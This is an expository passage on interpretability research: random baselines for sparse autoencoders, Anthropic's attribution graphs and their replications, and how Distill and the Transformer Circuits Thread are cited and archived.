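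In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores would reveal that a model had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each feature, a language model read some of the texts that activated it and wrote a description. The model then received passages with certain words marked and used the description to judge whether the feature responded to those words.

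The features of the random models often scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word in the input with new random numbers every time it appeared. The features from this control scored close to chance, so the test can give low scores when there is nothing to find.

Even a random network receives real text. Suppose each input is a sum of a few parts from a large set, written as *x* = D*z*, where *z* is mostly zeros. Multiplying it by a random matrix W gives W*x* = (WD)*z*. The parts now point in new directions, but each input still contains only a few of them, and an autoencoder can find them. Heap and colleagues showed with small artificial examples that random networks with nonlinear steps may preserve or even strengthen this structure. They left open which effect explains their results on language models.

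A feature that responds only to the word "river" in a random network would deserve its good score, and its page would be accurate. The page would just have no bearing on what training had taught the network. To find a difference, the researchers measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words:

H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds only to "river" has an H of 0, while one that responds equally to eight words has an H of 3. In the trained models, H rose in the later layers, as one would expect if the features became more abstract. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The researchers stressed that autoencoders may well find things in trained models that are absent from random ones, and that the usual scores don't show this.

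"Towards Monosemanticity" had run a similar test on its single-layer model, and the trained version scored clearly better than the randomized one. Heap and colleagues also found a gap for their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The check therefore worked on small models but did not carry over to the larger ones that people most want to understand.

A year later, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They first built artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on it. In the more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, and the fourth found 43%. Nearly all the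 features they found were common ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well without finding most of the true features.

The researchers then trained autoencoders on two real language models. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which stores the feature's direction. In one version, the researchers fixed the encoder at random values and trained the rest, and in another they did the same with the decoder. In a third, they trained the directions but kept them close to their random starting points.

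| Test | Random baselines | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These baselines are less random than they sound, because training always adjusts at least half of the autoencoder. In the third version, each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point, on a scale where 1 means identical. That still leaves plenty of room to learn, since a direction can meet this rule and have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to its starting point. The two stricter versions don't allow this. The results don't prove that fully trained features are meaningless, but anyone who cites a high score as evidence of success should show how a partly random autoencoder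 does on the same test.

### Brain scans and bar charts

None of these studies measured whether pictures made readers believe a claim more strongly. Psychologists and visualization researchers have measured this in other fields. In "Seeing Is Believing" (2008), David McCabe and Alan Castel reported that people rated the reasoning in short articles about brain research more highly when the articles came with a brain image than with a bar chart or no picture. Robert Michael and colleagues tried to build on the result and failed, so they repeated the original study in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. From the combined data, they concluded in 2013 that a brain image had little or no influence.

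Charts have a similar history. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in "Blinded with Science" that a trivial chart made people more likely to believe that a drug worked. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen ran four replications with 623 people in total and could not reproduce the effect. The charts seemed to improve understanding slightly but were no more persuasive than the text alone.

In these experiments, members of the public read short texts about medicine or psychology, and the pictures added little or no evidence. In interpretability, the readers are often specialists, and the picture may be the main evidence. The failed replications give some reason to doubt that pictures in general persuade people beyond the evidence. The BERT study describes a different problem, in which careful readers see a real pattern but draw the wrong conclusion about where it came from.

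### When structure is evidence

Olah had a principled reason to go on trusting pictures. Anthropic's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), by Olah and Jermyn, argues that interpretability is too young to rely mainly on numbers, because nobody yet knows which numbers to trust. They mention Anscombe's quartet, four sets of points with the same average, spread and correlation that look very different when plotted. They also describe how a change to their own team's sparse autoencoders looked promising in the summary statistics until people inspected the features and saw that the statistics had misled them. In their view, a paper can measure something rigorously and still fail if the measurement doesn't track the property that matters.

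As an alternative, Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern too detailed for chance or the measuring instrument to have produced. When Robert Hooke saw cells under a microscope in the 17th century, he didn't need a statistical test. The cells would have been a real discovery even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn think the same applies to the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors, because their pattern is far too regular to be noise.

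The argument is a good defence of cherry-picked examples when the claim is only that something exists. It is much weaker when the claim is about how common or important that thing is, because we can learn little about the other 10,000 neurons from one striking neuron.

Olah and Jermyn also require that the structure in a picture not come from another source, a condition many pictures fail. Their example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly influenced a network. Such maps can look impressive mainly because the photograph does. Example sentences have the same problem. People wrote them, so they have structure before any network processes them, and both Bolukbasi's random directions and Heap's random models produced convincing patterns from them.

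Feature visualizations meet the condition better, at least when they don't use a second model trained on photographs. They start as noise, and blurring can't produce a dog's face, so the face must come from the network. The Mona Lisa in the altered InceptionV1 also came from the network, where Geirhos and colleagues had put it. The picture was good evidence of structure in the network, but it didn't reliably show what the unit did with photographs.

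### What an interactive page can add

Olah and Jermyn think researchers reduce their results to single numbers partly because ordinary charts require it. Showing thousands of features without that reduction takes custom interfaces, often interactive ones. This is the best scientific argument for the interactive form, and it goes beyond Olah and Carter's 2017 case for clear teaching. A feature browser can include every feature, so a sceptical reader can open 50 at random and see how many make sense. Authors who know that someone might do this have a reason to choose fair examples.

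Opening pages at random would not have exposed the problem that Heap and colleagues found, however. In a browser for a random model, many pages could show a feature that responds neatly to one word. Readers would need to compare browsers for the random and trained models to see that the trained one looked no better. Similarly, anyone browsing BERT's neurons with only the Quora questions would have seen what looked like a song detector every time they returned to neuron 221. A menu for switching datasets would have quickly revealed the mistake. Authors who already build such pages could add a random-model browser and a dataset menu with little extra work, and these would help readers more than another 10,000 features.

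### Pictures and causal tests

Taken together, the studies suggest how far a picture can support each kind of claim, and what a researcher should do next:

| Claim | What the picture contributes | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This image or text excites the feature strongly | Enough, since anyone with the model can check it | Nothing |
| The network contains some structure of this kind | Strong evidence, if the data and the method could not have supplied it | A comparison with a random network |
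| The feature responds to curves in general | A good first guess | Weak responses, other datasets and artificial examples |
| Curves cause the feature to fire | A hypothesis | Changing the curve and measuring the response |
| The network uses the feature for a particular task | Very little | Removing or altering the feature, with controls |
| The method has found the features that training produced | Very little | Random baselines, and data whose true features are known |

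The work on curve detectors covered most of this list. Most features in a browser haven't been studied nearly as closely, and can't be when there are tens of thousands of them, so readers should treat their labels as first guesses.

Causal tests need baselines as much as pictures do. Random baselines did slightly better than full training on the only score in Korznikov's table that involved changing the model's behaviour.

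Researchers also disagree about what some interventions show. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing one direction inside a model can activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so an experiment can seem to find the part responsible for a behavior when it hasn't. They called this an interpretability illusion too. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answered that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under that definition, and that the examples found in practice came from how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the method. They still thought the criticism had pushed the field forward.

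## Attribution graphs: interactive tools released with a paper

A picture of what activates a feature doesn't show whether the network uses that feature for a particular task. On 27 March 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team published two papers that tried to find out, one prompt at a time, using interactive diagrams of features and the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small production model. Two months later, Anthropic released software that let anyone make such diagrams for a few public models.

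### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one token of the answer. The model's own neurons make poor building blocks, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trains a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neuron layers with features that are mostly inactive. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations, whereas a transcoder takes what goes into a neuron layer and predicts what comes out. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

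ŷ_n = Σ_{m ≤ n} D_{m→n} a_m

Here a_m is the activity of the features that read at layer m, D_{m→n} holds what each of those features writes to layer n, and ŷ_n is the approximation of layer n's output. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average.

The team then replaced the neurons with the features and ran the result, which they call the replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The team had left out prompts that the original model got wrong, as well as the easiest ones, on which it was more than 80% confident.

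Matching the original model half the time is not enough to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the team therefore builds a local replacement model, which copies the attention patterns from the real run and adds a correction wherever the transcoder is off. If the neurons output 10 and the features output 8, an "error node" supplies the missing 2. The local model then reproduces the original's answer exactly, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that it does so only because the error nodes supply whatever the transcoder misses. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features work as the neurons do. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it.

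With the attention patterns fixed, each feature's input is a sum. A connection's strength is the activity of the earlier feature times the weight between the two. For example, with invented numbers, a feature for saying "Austin" might receive 6 × 0.5 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 4 × 0.25 = 1 from a "say a capital" feature and 1 from an error node. The total is 5, and the fifth of it that comes from the error node is unexplained.

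Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the team prunes the graph. They ignore the signs of the connections and convert each node's inputs into shares that add up to 1. To get one node's influence on the answer, they multiply the shares along each path between them and add up the paths. If A is the table of shares, this is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, if the answer gets 60% of its input from "say Austin" and 40% directly from "Texas", and "say Austin" gets half of its own input from "Texas", the influence of "Texas" is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. By default the team keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, a threshold they call arbitrary. This usually removes nine in ten nodes.

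On one prompt, tightening the threshold from 95% to the default cut the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and lowered the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.

People then label each remaining feature from the texts that activate it and merge related features into groups called supernodes. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but the researchers group them because only the word's first letter matters here. They tried to automate the grouping, but none of the methods they tried covered every case. They didn't measure how sensible their groups were, and left readers to judge.

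The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it on the original model. They suppress or boost a group of features and check whether the other groups and the answer change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

In the simplest example in the second paper, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized the answer.

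In the graph, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, and the word "capital" feeds features for saying the name of a capital. Both lead to features for saying "Austin". Besides this two-step route, the graph has direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their feature labels and groups before running the interventions. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that weren't capitals.

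The researchers also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and collected the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is the best evidence in the example that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, since a memorized link between Dallas and Austin would not explain the new answer. Swaps with places other than US states sometimes worked too, but the new features had to be activated more strongly.

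The changes inside the network are weaker evidence for the graph than they look. The researchers alter features over a range of layers and hold everything within that range at its altered value, so direct effects inside the range automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and consider changes in the model's answer the most important check.

Anthropic's summary for a wider audience, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), described the model as combining independent facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response", although the paper had found evidence of both.

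The best-known example is a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" made it end the line with "habit". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. They wrote in the summary that Claude plans many words ahead. In the paper, they added that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always plan.

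### What a reader can open

Both papers show their main examples as simplified drawings that link to the fuller graphs. Readers can hover over a box to see the features inside it. In the full graph, they can click on a node, follow its connections, and see texts that activate the feature strongly or weakly and the tokens it makes more likely. They can also select nodes to build a smaller graph of their own.

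Before readers saw the graphs, the authors had made most of the choices, including which prompts to show, how much to prune, which features to group together and what to call them. The drawings also leave out "boring" features, such as those that just register that a prompt is about mathematics. Readers can still check the labels. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds to Texan law and government, which the authors judged irrelevant to the Dallas prompt.

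Lindsey and colleagues call the interface one of their most important advances over earlier work, because they found the raw graphs of little use on their own. They warn that it takes time to learn, and they wrote the paper so that readers can follow it without the interface. Readers of either page can't enter a new prompt or alter a feature, so they can't check the interventions themselves. Victor wanted readers to be able to change an author's model and see the results, which these pages don't allow.

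### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they found this hard to quantify. The published examples are all successes. They wrote that even in those, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. They gave no percentage for that fraction, and the available scores measure slightly different things. The transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a sample graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back to the prompt and the rest to error nodes.

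*Circuit Tracing* gives a concrete case for each of the main gaps:

| What the graph misses | Example |
|---|---|
| Why the model attends to one word and not another | After "Aunt Sally … Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model looked there because "Aunt" came before it |
| Whatever the transcoder fails to capture | In a garbled request for password-stealing software, nearly every node on the garbled words is an error node, so nobody can trace why the model refused |
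| Features that are inactive because others suppressed them | Familiar names switch off "can't answer" features, which by default don't appear in the graph |
| General concepts split into narrow features | Haiku completed twelve prompts with "during", but no single feature was active in all of them |
| Steps that the transcoder merges | "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features may reinforce each other over several layers, but the graph shows only one early step |

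The first gap is awkward because induction heads are missing, and their discovery made the team's 2021 method famous. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that some might see this as a regression.

The last gap comes partly from the training penalty. Each feature's penalty is proportional to tanh(c × length of the vector it writes × activity), where c is a constant. If two features in successive layers each write a vector of length 1, and c times the activity is 1, their penalties add up to 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. One equally active early feature that writes both outputs has a length of √2 and a penalty of about 0.89. If the second step depends entirely on the first, the penalty is therefore lower for a transcoder that skips the intermediate step, even if the model takes that step.

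The team also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one (1 would mean identical rankings). Predictions were reasonably good about a layer after a change but much worse in later layers.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a trained person reading a graph can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. Anthropic put the time at a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. If recognising a failure takes as long as understanding a success, and one graph in four succeeds, each useful graph takes four to eight hours. Lindsey and colleagues cautioned against using the method for safety audits yet, because it could easily miss a problem,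 so finding none would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

### From notebooks to Neuronpedia

In 2018 Distill's editors described engagement with a paper as a spectrum, running from reading through interactive diagrams and notebooks to new experiments. Few readers went far along it, since only about 3% of those who saw a link to a notebook opened it. Later tools from the same circle of researchers sit at different points on the spectrum:

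| Date | Tool | What a user could do |
|---|---|---|
| By 2018 | Distill's notebooks | Rerun and change the code behind a diagram |
| 2019 | Activation Atlas | Explore a map of the visual concepts inside InceptionV1 |
| 2020 | Weight explorer for InceptionV1 | Look up the weights connecting its neurons |
| 2023 | Feature browser of "Towards Monosemanticity" | Open a page for each feature of a one-layer language model |
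| March 2025 | Graphs in the two Anthropic papers | Explore graphs that the authors had made |
| May 2025 | circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia | Make graphs for new prompts, alter features and see how the output changes |

InceptionV1's weights were public, so anyone could test a claim about the network by experimenting on it. Claude's weights were not public, so readers of the 2025 papers could only look at what Anthropic had prepared. The tools released in May let readers run experiments again, but on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) named two, Gemma 2 2B from Google and Llama 3.2 1B from Meta, both much less capable than Haiku.

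Two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the software library, *circuit-tracer*, which uses the same interface as the papers. Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia, its website of feature pages for open models. Lin (2025), who leads Decode Research, explained in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that visitors could type a prompt into Neuronpedia, wait a few seconds and share the resulting graph by its web address. Researchers could also upload graphs made with other software.

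Users made almost 5,000 graphs in the first fifteen days, and the total later passed 7,000. Reading one carefully takes one to two hours, so reading them all that way would take three and a half to seven years of full-time work, and so people probably only glanced at most of them.

Neuronpedia's users also depended more on automatic labels than Ameisen and colleagues, who had sometimes started from such labels but found human ones more reliable. Lin reported that the site's older labelling method, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had called one feature "citation numbers" when the feature predicted that the next token would be "8". A new method labelled it "say 8", but Lin warned that this method might miss patterns spread over longer passages.

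### What people found with the tools

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind combined their results in a report on Neuronpedia. Two of the lead contributors had also led the original papers, so it isn't an outside review. But EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own version of the method, which is better evidence than rerunning Anthropic's code.

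The main result also held in a weaker model, Gemma 2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", it activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, again alongside shortcuts. Researchers also used the tools to discover that Llama 3.2 1B has features that track where a clause ends. The model uses them to interpret fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file", in which "the file" could belong to either of two clauses. Altering these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

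Other results were harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with features for "-ent" itself. The groups couldn't tell whether the models really work this way or whether the transcoder had split one feature into several. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found sensible features, but also one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Its results also differed somewhat from what earlier researchers had found with other methods.

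The joint report's most important correction concerns arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two routes at once. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other finds the last digit using "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Other researchers had evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Ameisen's team knew about that work and thought their features showed essentially the same method.

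Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warned that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. Similarly, a list of every sum of two times on a clock would give the right answers without showing that the hours form a circle. The lookup table in an addition graph may therefore reflect the transcoder more than the model. The researchers also described attribution graphs as execution traces, because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. In many cases, there were too many error nodes to trace anything important.

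The joint report partly confirmed the original papers' findings on technical choices. Cross-layer transcoders usually beat the simpler kind that handles one layer at a time, but the simpler kind, which the first public release used, was "not dramatically worse". Ameisen and colleagues had found that training went much worse unless they shuffled the data, but the joint report found that skipping this step hardly affected the final result. One attempt brought the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's without improving the explanation, since the share of influence that researchers could trace back to the prompt fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

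Training time probably helps explain why so much of this work used small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder on one Nvidia H100 chip would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. By March 2026, outsiders had their own library for training these transcoders, *CLT-Forge* (2026).

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen used circuit-tracer to return to the question of planning. They say a model is planning only if it represents the future word before producing it and this representation affects what it writes. These conditions make the claim easier to refute than it was in the rabbit example, although Hanna had helped write the tool and Ameisen had led the paper that introduced the method.

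Others have applied the method to different kinds of model. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses it on networks that generate images by gradually removing noise. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, and can't explain a whole image.

People still do much of the interpretation. Ameisen's team had been unable to automate the grouping and labelling of features, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to do this with less human work. But in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends circuit tracing to models that take both pictures and text, human experts still worked out the final circuit from each graph.

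## Archiving, citation and dead links on two sites

The articles on distill.pub and transformer-circuits.pub can be reached at their web addresses only while somebody keeps the sites running, as can the attribution graphs that Neuronpedia's users share by link. Distill has published nothing since 2021, while Anthropic still runs and updates the Transformer Circuits Thread. But Distill made better long-term arrangements, because its founders wanted libraries to treat it as a journal.

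### One article and its identifiers

"Zoom In", the opening article of the Circuits thread, has the DOI 10.23915/distill.00024.001. The part before the slash belongs to Distill, which chose the rest, using 00024 for the thread and 001 for the article. The DOI system looks up the whole string in a registry and sends the reader's browser to the address the publisher last recorded. If Distill moved to a new domain, its editors could update that record, and old citations that used the DOI would still work.

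But somebody has to update the record, and a DOI with an outdated record breaks like any other link. This is a risk for a journal on indefinite hiatus, especially if Google still owns the domain, as Anderson found it did in 2018.

Distill's ISSN, 2476-0757, identifies the journal as a whole. In The Scholarly Kitchen, Anderson dismissed getting one as a clerical step that thousands of periodicals complete, and he was right that an ISSN is no sign of quality. But a commenter on his article described what can happen without one. The commenter was helping an author with a plagiarism claim against another technology company's house journal, which had no ISSN, contact details or publication dates and seemed to have disappeared. Nobody at the company wanted to help.

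Distill's *Information for Archivists & Librarians* explains how the editors assigned articles to volumes and issues. They published each article as soon as its review was complete, then grouped each month's articles into an issue numbered after the month. The first issue, from September, was therefore Volume 1, Issue 9. The page lists 33 issues, ending with Volume 6, Issue 9, from September 2021. Months without an article have no issue, so a librarian might search for issues that don't exist, such as Volume 1, Issue 11.

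### How authors cite the two sites

Each Distill article ends with a citation for readers to copy. The one for "Zoom In" includes the web address and the DOI but no volume or issue. Olah and colleagues also cite the journal inconsistently in that article, listing "Activation Atlas" as volume 4, issue 3, article e15, but giving only the year and DOI for "Feature Visualization".

Other authors sometimes leave out the DOI when they cite Distill articles. *NeuroViz* (2026), which presents a tool for watching a network train, cites three Distill articles that have DOIs but gives the DOI for only one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites "Feature Visualization" by its web address. Two papers aren't enough to tell how common this is, but both are recent and come from fields that know Distill well. If the page moves, a citation without a DOI stops working and the reader has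 to search for the title.

Articles on the Transformer Circuits Thread don't have DOIs of their own. Goodfire, for example, cites "Towards Monosemanticity" by its title, 25 authors, year and the site's name. Many papers cite "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" as volume 1, number 1, page 12 of the Thread, although the site has no volumes or page numbers. Authors copy this citation from Google Scholar.

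Two of the site's 2022 papers, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" and "Toy Models of Superposition", are also on arXiv, which now registers a DOI for every preprint. Each therefore has a permanent identifier and a copy that Anthropic doesn't host, but the copy is a PDF without the interactive diagrams.

Anthropic's short notes are harder to cite. The site's index describes the January, February and March 2024 issues of Circuits Updates identically, as a collection of small updates from the team. Anyone crediting Conerly's recipe for training sparse autoencoders has to cite the whole April issue or link to a heading inside it. Distill avoided this problem in the adversarial examples discussion by giving each comment its own DOI.

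Readers can't tell from a web address which version of a page a citing author saw. This matters for notes that change after publication, like Chen and Batson's. For a Distill article, readers can use its GitHub repository to look up the text as it stood on a given day.

### What the indexes hold

Google Scholar finds papers by crawling the web, so it covers both sites. ML Anthology is a catalogue of machine learning papers with a page for each, normally including the abstract. Distill's articles have a sentence under the title instead of an abstract, so ML Anthology wrote its own summaries and labelled them as such.

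The summaries help people search, but they can lose some of the authors' caution. According to ML Anthology's summary, the article by Olah and colleagues "proposes three claims as the foundation of the circuits research agenda", but the summary omits their word for those claims, "speculative". It also weakens the first claim, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, to say only that networks contain meaningful features.

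ML Anthology gives the correct DOI, but the URL in its ready-made citation leads to its own summary page. Anyone who copies the citation without the DOI, as the *NeuroViz* paper did for two articles, sends readers to that page instead of the article.

Threads also make papers and citations harder to count. ML Anthology's *Distill 2020* page lists 13 papers, but two are the overview pages for the Circuits thread and the thread on self-organizing systems. Some authors cite the Circuits thread as a whole and others cite one of its articles, so its citations are spread over several records. An average number of citations per paper, like the one Distill's editors published in 2018, would depend on whether overview pages count as papers.

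### Why a PDF is easier to keep

A PDF normally contains its own text, fonts and figures, so a library needs only that file to keep the paper. To display an interactive article, a browser may have to fetch scripts, data files and images from several places. In "Zoom In", by Olah and colleagues, a script produces the reference numbers, so a program that saves only the plain text leaves an empty "(e.g. )" in a sentence about earlier visualizations. A printout of the article on a Princeton University course site keeps the twelve reference numbers missing from that sentence.

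The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of web pages, stores the files that a page requests while the archive's software is visiting. If a diagram requests more data only when a reader clicks on a neuron, the saved copy may look complete but fail at the first click. Goh's momentum diagrams calculate everything from a few numbers, so a copy of the page and its scripts should keep working. A feature browser may load a separate file for each of thousands of features, and a saved copy could be missing many of them.

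A page that depends on more servers also has more ways to fail. Suppose each server has a 97% chance (an invented figure) of surviving any given year. A page that needs one server then has a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of being intact after ten years, and a page that needs five has a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰). This assumes the servers fail independently. If one company runs all five, they are more likely to survive or disappear together, so the chance is higher than 22%.

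The first four pages of the Princeton printout link to 13 web hosts. One holds part of the evidence, but most of the others matter little, such as the authors' home pages and a German text archive. Google's research blog, which the article also cites, has changed its address since the post appeared in 2015.

### The weight explorer

"Zoom In" describes a car-detecting neuron, number 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1. Readers can check the claim by following links to the weight explorer, which has pages for that neuron and for three neurons in the previous layer (237, 373 and 491). These pages are in rented storage on Google's cloud service, not on distill.pub, so the links work only while someone keeps the account open and leaves the files where they are. The article's DOI wouldn't help if the links broke, because it leads to the article, not to these pages.

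Researchers have used the explorer for more than checking "Zoom In". *Image Model Interpretability*, part of a list of open research problems, suggests using it to look for new circuits. If the bucket closed, people could still read "Zoom In", but they would have to download the network and write code to inspect the weights.

OpenAI released a related tool, Microscope, in 2020. It showed images for every neuron in the important layers of eight or nine vision networks (the announcement gives both numbers), and each neuron had its own web address. OpenAI's example was the same car neuron, with the wheel detector (373) and window detector (237) that feed into it. Because several versions of InceptionV1 exist, a link also identified which one a claim was about.

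In that sense Microscope gave neurons the kind of identifier that a DOI gives papers. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* reported that OpenAI saw the tool's main value in "persistent, shared artifacts" for long-term comparison. But in the announcement, OpenAI did not commit to keeping the tool running for any length of time, and a company can remove pages from its site whenever it chooses.

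Outsiders have since made their own versions. One viewer on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, has a page for each neuron, such as *conv2d0 · Channel 0*. Each page shows a synthetic image and the ten photographs that activate the neuron most, and marks the part of each photograph responsible. Youngjin Shin built a playground that reproduces the method of *Feature Visualization* for more than 1,500 units of InceptionV1.

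These projects were possible because the network's weights are public, and they are good evidence that a lost tool can be rebuilt. However, they replace only the pictures, not the weight explorer's record of connections, and a new synthetic image may differ from the original. Rebuilding also takes a lot of computing time; OpenAI estimated that visualising a network systematically could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor.

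The new tools can disappear in the same way. The source of the Hugging Face page contains the placeholder "Activation image will appear here", which a script replaces with the picture. An archive that saved the page without running the script would keep only the placeholder.

### How much disappears

Three studies give a rough idea of the danger:

| Study | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
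| Pew Research Center, "When Online Content Disappears" (2024) | Sampled almost a million web pages saved between 2013 and 2023 and checked in October 2023 whether they still worked | 25% had gone, including 38% of those from 2013 |
| Mikael Laakso, Lisa Matthias and Najko Jahn, "Open Is Not Forever" (2021) | Compared lists of open-access journals and used the Internet Archive to trace missing ones | 174 journals vanished from the web between 2000 and 2019 |
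| Martin Eve, "Digital Scholarly Journals Are Poorly Preserved" (2024) | Looked for about 7.4 million works with Crossref DOIs in the main preservation archives | 58% were in at least one archive and 28% were in none; Eve excluded the other 14%, for example because they were too recent |

Pew sampled all kinds of pages, including shops and news sites, so its rates don't apply directly to research articles. Older pages were more likely to have disappeared, and only 8% of those from 2023 were gone. Distill has done well by that standard, since its articles from 2016 are still online.

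Laakso and colleagues studied free-to-read, often small journals, which are much more like Distill. Their figure of 174 vanished journals is a count, not a rate, and is probably too low, because journals that no list ever included would be very hard to find. They also identified about 900 journals that were still online but seemed to have stopped publishing, and warned that these could also vanish. Distill has likewise been online but inactive since 2021.

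Leaving out the works he excluded, Eve found no archived copy of about a third, though these may still be on their publishers' sites. A DOI doesn't guarantee that anyone has saved the article, because Crossref stores information about papers, not the papers themselves.

### What each remedy preserves

LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", is a system in which libraries hold copies of the same journal and their computers compare and repair them. Anderson noted in 2018 that Distill was considering it, and in 2026 Distill still said it intended to investigate joining. Distill already relied on global copies of its data, the Internet Archive and its public GitHub repositories. The global copies protect against disk failure, but not against the owner closing the site.

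Distill also released its articles under a Creative Commons licence and invited institutions to archive them without asking permission. The licence doesn't cover figures borrowed from other publications, so a library can copy nearly everything in "Zoom In" but has to check the rights to a few pictures.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| DOI with an up-to-date record | The route from an old citation to the article | The article itself |
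| Internet Archive | The page and the files it requested during the visit | Data that loads after a click |
| LOCKSS or a similar network | Several independent copies of a journal's files | Tools on other servers |
| Public GitHub repository | Source code, reviews and earlier versions | Data kept elsewhere, and everything if GitHub removes it |
| PDF on arXiv | The text and one state of each diagram | Anything the reader could operate |
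| Deposit in a research archive such as Zenodo | A fixed copy of the code, data and weights, with its own DOI | A running page |
| Recording of a browser session | Every state the person recording it opened | Every state they didn't open |
| Rebuilding from public weights | The method, and usually the finding | The exact images the authors studied |

The weight explorer would benefit most from the deposit. Zenodo, which CERN runs, accepts up to 50 gigabytes per record by default. The article could cite the deposit's DOI next to its link to the live pages, and if the storage bucket closed, readers could download the files and open them locally.

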